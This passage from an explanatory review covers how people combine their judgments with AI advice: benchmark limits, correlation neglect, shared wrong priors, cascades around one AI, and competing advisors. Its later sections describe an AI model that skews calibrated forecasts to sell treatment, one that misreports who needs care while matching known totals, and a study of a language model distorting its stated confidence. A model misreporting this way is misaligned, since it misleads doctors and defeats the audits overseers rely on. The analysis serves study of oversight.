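The paper's data don't establish its further claim that the AI with more complementary information improved people's estimates more. Averaged over all explanations, the reductions were 6.24 and 5.96 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the AI with less complementary information did slightly better. The significance tests also appear to treat all 5,052 pairs of guesses as independent, although each person contributed 12, so even the effect of the highlights is less certain than its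 p-values of 0.002 and 0.010 suggest.

The two AIs could remove only 4.6 and 2.0 points of error, by the paper's information measure. People improved by more than that in every condition, presumably because the advice also corrected systematic errors in their first guesses. Those corrections may be why the AI with less new information was nearly as useful as the other.

### What the benchmark misses

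A benchmark built from records can understate what a person knows. In a chest X-ray analysis, Guo and colleagues used radiologists' written reports as the human decisions, but a program had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". Each of the five AI models they tested added at least 20% of the total available value to these labels. Some of what the models added may already have been in the full reports or known to the radiologists. Even the labels added something to every model, so the radiologists had information that the models lacked.

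In the two-coin case, both parties always answer 1/2. If the records contain only these answers, the measured value of complementation is zero, and the pair appears to have used all its information. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper on unexploited information that they can account for complements only among the signals they observe.

People can also look better at using the AI than they are when the records omit other information they received, such as a biopsy result a doctor overhears after giving a first answer.

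Limited data can push the estimate in either direction. Every scan is different, so an analyst who treats each one as its own category will find that one party or the other was right in every disagreement. In the example with 100 patients, this would give a benchmark of 94 instead of 84. Guo and colleagues use this calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check the result on data they held back. If the grouping ignored whether scans were sharp, the lower bound in the example would be 76, and the value of complementation would be between 0 and 18. Their main results for the three experiments use the upper bound, but they report that the lower bound leads to the same conclusions.

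The estimated value of information also depends on the statistical method. For the same chest X-ray data, the 2025 paper estimates the value of the image at 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting and 0.076 with a neural network. The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest. The neural network gave the lowest estimate even though it predicted the outcomes best.

### Agreement that adds confidence but no evidence

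The benchmark measures how much people lose but doesn't explain why. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out the consequences of one possible cause, correlation neglect (counting shared evidence twice).

Suppose houses in a town sell for $200,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $40,000. A house's value can also be estimated from recent sales nearby, and that estimate is typically off by $40,000 too. For one house, the nearby sales give an estimate of $260,000. The town average and the nearby sales are equally reliable, so a buyer estimates $230,000, halfway between them. An AI that has analysed the same sales also estimates $230,000.

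The buyer and the AI agree and have the same information, so the pooled-information posterior is still centred on $230,000, with a typical error of about $28,300. But a buyer who thinks the AI used different sales will treat their two estimates of $260,000 as independent and average them with the town's $200,000 to get $240,000. The buyer now expects a typical error of $23,100. Over many such houses, the actual typical error would be $29,800, which is worse than if the buyer had never consulted the AI.

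The overlap is usually partial. In the framework, the person and the AI each average a set of clues, and the *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The table shows the average squared error as a fraction of the error from using the town average alone, assuming the town average, the person's clues and the AI's clues are equally informative.

| Overlap | Person alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Best use of the two estimates | All clues pooled |
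|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 | 0.400 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A person who ignores the overlap expects an error of 0.333 in every row. At 75% overlap, the advice has no benefit on average. This person's error is then 0.056 higher than the error from pooling the evidence, and 0.033 of that gap comes from misusing the AI's estimate. The other 0.022 would remain even with perfect reasoning, because the person can't tell from two averages which clues they share.

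More generally in this framework, advice always helps such a person if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs. Above half, advice helps only if the AI is strong enough, and a weak AI does harm. For example, if the overlap is 60% and the person's clues are as informative as the town average, the AI needs at least 40% as much evidence as the person has. If the overlap is above 75%, the advised person never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however strong the AI is.

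These results are theoretical, and people don't always gain confidence when an AI agrees with them. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people estimated the probability that the person in a photo was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. On average they moved their estimates 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict, but they hardly moved when the AI agreed with an estimate that was already above about 62% or below about 31%.

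Someone who treated the verdict as independent evidence would have changed their estimate much more. If the AI were right 80% of the time for both age groups, an estimate of 70% should rise to 90% after an "over" verdict. But the person and the AI had looked at the same photo, so keeping the original estimate may have been sensible. Participants also differed widely around the average, and only 47% individually met the researchers' test for this pattern.

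Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists ignored the overlap and gave the AI too little weight, two mistakes that can partly cancel out. In the house example with complete overlap, a buyer who gives the AI's evidence half the weight it would deserve if it were independent has an error of 0.52, compared with 0.556 at full weight. With no overlap, halving the weight raises the error from 0.333 to 0.36.

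## When both parties share an error or the outcome is never seen

Two parties can pool all their evidence and still be wrong if they share a mistaken belief about how reliable it is. Take the clinic with two tests again, where half of the patients are ill. The doctor and the model still believe that each test is right for 80% of patients, but the real figure is 60%, with independent errors. After two positive results they agree on a 0.94 probability of disease, as before, which is the pooled-information posterior M under their shared prior. But two positive results from 60% tests multiply the odds of disease by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so only 69% of these patients are ill.

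The error identity from the first section assumes a correct prior, so it needs a small change. Let M* be the posterior that someone would compute from the same two results and the tests' real accuracy. Then

E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − M*)²] + E[(M* − a)²],

which over all patients comes to 0.263 = 0.231 + 0.032. The agreed belief a equals M, so the 0.032 comes entirely from the wrong prior and not from failed aggregation. The parties expect an average error of 0.118. They would do better to ignore both tests and always say 1/2, which has an error of 0.25.

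If the clinic learns who was ill, it can find the problem quickly with a calibration audit. Among 77 patients, about 20 will have two positive results, and about 14 of those will be ill, rather than the 19 the parties expect. If the tests were as good as the parties believe, a count of 14 or lower would occur in fewer than one audit in a thousand.

If nobody learns the outcomes, a single conversation gives no evidence of an error, because the doctor and the model exchange the same reports they would exchange with better tests. A long record does give evidence, because two independent tests that are right 80% of the time should conflict for 32% of patients, and these conflict for 48%. After a hundred patients, that gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The parties could then tell that some shared belief was wrong, but not which one. For example, two tests that are right only 40% of the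 time would also conflict for 48% of patients.

Even this clue disappears if the tests share their errors. Suppose both tests detect the same blood marker. Each reads the marker correctly 80% of the time, but the marker matches the disease in only two thirds of patients, so each test is still right about the disease 60% of the time.

| | Tests as good as believed | 60% accurate, independent errors | 60% accurate, shared marker |
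|---|---|---|---|
| Tests conflict | 32% | 48% | 32% |
| Agreed belief after two positives | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Patients ill after two positives | 94% | 69% | 65% |
| Average squared error of agreed belief | 0.118 | 0.263 | 0.294 |

With the shared marker, every combination of messages occurs exactly as often as it would if the parties were right about the tests, so no analysis of the transcripts could reveal the error, however many patients they covered.

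### What the outputs of similar agents can prove

*Multi-Agent Screening* proves a general version of this. In its setting, AI agents pick out items, such as papers worth accepting, for a human assessor whose time is limited. Agents built on similar models tend to err together, so the paper assumes that their outputs depend on the right answer only through a shared representation Z, which is the marker in the clinic example.

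Let η(z) be the probability that Y = 1 when Z = z. The agents respond only to Z, so their outputs have the same distribution whatever η is. The outputs therefore can't be used to distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. A test that matches the marker 80% of the time could be right about the disease anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. A majority vote of many such tests almost always matches the marker, so its accuracy on the disease could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%.

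The theorem also sets a minimum error rate, the average of the smaller of η(Z) and 1 − η(Z). For the marker this rate is 1/3, and more tests can't lower it, though they make the parties more confident. If a doctor and a model both believed the errors were independent, they would agree on a 99.9999% probability of illness after ten positive results, but only about 67% of such patients would be ill.

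These results require Z to stay the same as agents join. A doctor who notices something during an examination may have evidence about the disease that doesn't pass through the marker, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Some statistical methods can estimate agents' error rates from their agreement alone if the errors are independent given a hidden factor. But these methods estimate errors about the hidden factor, and the agents' outputs can't show whether that factor is the disease or only a marker for it.

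### Which assumptions connect agreement to the outcome

In the Bayesian theorems, only a correct common prior links the agreed belief to the outcome, but Aumann's theorem doesn't require the prior to be correct. The calibration-based theorems rely on revealed outcomes instead, so if no outcomes are revealed, the Converse algorithm has no tally to use in choosing its replies.

The proof of Aumann's agreement theorem also uses four assumptions that the theorem does not state, which Lederman (2014) identifies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge which prior the parties share, that both update it by Bayes' rule, that both update only on true propositions, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Relaxing any one of these assumptions can leave two people with the same prior in open and permanent disagreement.

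In one of Lederman's examples, two agents called Evens and Odds estimate the probability that a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns only which pair the number is in (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6) and always gives 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is in the lower or upper half. If the number is 1, both agents start from the prior that all six numbers are equally likely, and Odds gives 1/3 because only one of 1, 2 and 3 is even. If the number were in the upper half, Odds would start from a different prior, under which 5 is four times as likely as either 4 or 6, and would again give 1/3.

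So their estimates differ even though they share a prior and the estimates are common knowledge. Odds knows that they share a prior but can't be sure that Evens knows it. If the number were 3, Evens couldn't rule out 4, and at 4 their priors would differ. In another example, it is common knowledge that the two parties share a prior, but not which prior it is, and their estimates stay at 2/3 and 1/2. A doctor who can't inspect a model's prior may be in a similar position even if the two priors match.

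None of the four assumptions guarantees that the prior is correct. The truth condition covers only the evidence. In the clinic with the shared marker, both tests did come back positive, so the doctor and the model can satisfy all four assumptions and still be wrong about what a positive result means.

### Starting from different priors

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) lets each party start with its own prior instead of a common one. The parties exchange estimates, and after each round an algorithm looks for a single prior that could have produced everyone's current beliefs. Once it finds one, the parties adopt it and continue with a version of Aaronson's protocol. For two parties and one task with D possible states, the paper's bound on the number of messages is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). D can be very large, since thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow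 about a billion states.

The prior they arrive at may be wrong. The algorithm turns the parties' beliefs into constraints on how likely each state is relative to others, and it accepts any prior that satisfies them, without using outcomes. If the doctor and the model both wrongly put the tests' accuracy at 80%, their beliefs fit a common prior from the start, and the algorithm accepts that incorrect prior immediately.

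The proof that the parties will find a common prior also seems to have a gap. It assumes that as long as they disagree, one of them will soon learn something from a message. But suppose neither has any private evidence, and the doctor starts at 0.9 and the model at 0.6. Neither message then rules out any state, and no single prior fits both beliefs, so they will disagree forever.

Nayebi calls the framework's notion of safety "relative", because the goal is for the AI to agree with the human, whatever the human prefers. That makes sense for questions about what the human wants, because the human is the authority on those. But a doctor can be wrong about whether a patient has a disease, and by this standard an AI that had adopted the doctor's mistaken view of the tests would still count as aligned.

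### Many people who follow one AI

Asking more people helps a hospital catch a shared error only if their answers add evidence. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse users who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression of the story and sees the earlier users' verdicts, along with an AI prediction that is the same for everyone.

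Suppose users' private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. The first user should follow the AI even if their own impression disagrees, because the AI is more reliable. Their verdict therefore reveals nothing about their impression. The second user then has no more evidence than the first did, so they also follow the AI, as does everyone after them. Rational users will all repeat the AI's prediction, right or wrong, whenever the AI is at least as accurate as one private impression, a condition Lu and colleagues call the Gateway.

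If ten users call the story true, a reader who treats their verdicts as independent will multiply the odds by 7/3 for each verdict and reach 99.98%. The correct probability is 85%, the accuracy of the AI, however many users agree.

If the AI is less accurate than a private impression, the first users reveal what they think and can overturn its mistakes. So a crowd can do better if users trust the AI less than each of them rationally should. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and private impressions are still right 70% of the time. If everyone follows the AI, the crowd is right 75% of the time. If users instead treated the AI as slightly weaker than their own impressions, the paper's formulas imply that the crowd would be right about 82% of the time. It would correct 62% of the AI's mistakes and overturn only 11% of its correct predictions. Following the AI is better only if it is right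 more than about 84.5% of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared this theory with data from an earlier experiment in which 480 sequences of 11 people judged news stories, with no AI in a third of the sequences. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions only about 51.5%, so ideal reasoners would all have copied the AI, but the participants didn't. Those who saw the AI's prediction after forming an impression gave the prediction, on average, about half as much weight as the impression, though a minority relied on it enough to start a cascade immediately. The AI still influenced the groups strongly: when it was wrong, groups that saw its prediction were right well under half the time, while groups without it were right around 54% of the time.

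### An advisor with its own aims

All these failures can occur even if both parties are honest. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities but has a stake in what the listener does. The listener acts on the forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test on past outcomes.

In Jain and Perchet's example, the true chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. An honest expert passes the test, but so does one who says 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, and 40% on all other days. It rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. The second expert's average squared error is 0.24, nearly as bad as always saying 50%, while the honest expert's is 0.16. They prove that in the long run, an expert can group days with different true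 probabilities in any way and still pass, as long as each forecast equals the average true probability for its group.

An advisor can use this freedom to change decisions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an 80% chance of a disease and half have a 20% chance, and doctors treat anyone whose chance is at least 60%. If a model reported these chances, doctors would treat half of the patients. A model whose owner sells the treatment could instead report 60% for all the 80% patients and for half of the 20% patients, and 20% for the rest. Doctors would then treat three quarters of the patients, and a third of those treated would have only a 20% chance of being ill. The audit would not detect the problem, because 60% of the patients given 60% are ill. To detect it, the clinic would have to find something in the patients' data that separates the two groups.

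Checking an AI's claims against known totals is even less effective. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a designer who knows that 40% of a population needs treatment. A misaligned AI can falsely report which people need it and still match the 40%.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) reports that a current language model distorts its stated confidence when it has an incentive to. The model played a two-period delegation game in which honest reporting is not an equilibrium. It misreported at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction, even when the experimenters ensured its underlying estimates were calibrated. Most of the resulting loss came from information that even a sophisticated user couldn't recover from the reports.

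### Competition between advisors

Agreement protocols assume that the parties state their true beliefs. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee without that assumption. Their user consults several AIs, none of which needs to share the user's goals. The guarantee requires some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, to be within ε of the user's utility for every action and outcome.

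Their example is a doctor whose diagnostic models come from rival drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug. Each model's utility includes the patient's health just as the doctor's does, but it is 0.2 higher when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and 0.2 lower when the doctor prescribes the rival's. The two biases cancel, so the average of the models' utilities equals the doctor's utility, and ε is 0.

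The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, in which no AI could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every such equilibrium, the user's expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide, as long as that AI could teach the user the best action. Suppose the two drug companies' models have reached an equilibrium in which the doctor does worse than that. Whichever model switched to behaving like the aligned AI, the doctor would learn the best action. The doctor's utility would then rise, and the models' average utility would rise by the same amount. At least one model would therefore gain by switching, so the models could not have been in equilibrium.

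The condition fails if the advisors are biased in the same direction. If both companies would rather the doctor prescribe any drug than none, no weighted average removes that bias. This theorem also requires the user to know how each AI behaves and to respond optimally, though Collina and colleagues prove other versions for less sophisticated users. They tested the condition on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion polls, and found that the best weighted mix of many language models' ratings matched a target much better than any single model did.

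Competition doesn't correct a shared mistake. The theorem assumes a commonly known prior, and its standard is the best use of the user's and the AIs' combined information under that prior. If everyone believes that the two tests are 80% accurate, competing advisors will lead the doctor to a belief of 0.94, even if that accuracy figure is wrong.

### Spot checks and late outcomes

A hospital can often partly restore the link between agreed beliefs and actual outcomes by paying to find out some of those outcomes. In the clinic with the shared marker, the error never shows up in the transcripts. But if the hospital gave a definitive test to 20 randomly chosen patients with two positive results, it would find about 13 ill instead of the expected 19.

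The choice of patients matters because hospitals usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients they already suspect of having the disease. *Multi-Agent Screening* works through a similar case in which three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Their decisions show that 60% of the passed papers are good, but not how many of the other 800 are. The reviewers could have found all the good papers or as few as 13% of them. If the experts also judged 192 of those 800, chosen at random, the venue could estimate how many good papers the reviewers missed, to within 50 papers with 95% confidence. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of AI reviewers.

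For crowds that follow one AI, Lu and colleagues suggest watching how long users take to settle on a verdict. If users trust the AI less than their own impressions, they take longer on average when the AI is wrong, so a slow consensus is a reason to consult an expert. Giving users separate AI predictions was a more reliable remedy in the researchers' simulations, but it depends on the predictions having independent errors, which models built on similar data may not have.

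Late outcomes help too, but errors can accumulate in the meantime. If a clinic sees 100 patients a month and learns each outcome after a year, the doctor and the model will have agreed about 1,200 patients before anyone can check the first. If the tests or the patients change during that year, the outcomes may no longer apply to current patients.

Spot checks would expose the 0.94, but not the 60% from the model whose owner sells the treatment, because that forecast is correct on average. Spot checks are also only as accurate as the reference they use. *Multi-Agent Screening* defines the right answer as whatever the assessor would decide. If the clinic's "definitive" test measured the same blood marker perfectly, it would be positive for 94% of the patients with two positive results, and the doctor and the model would appear perfectly calibrated.
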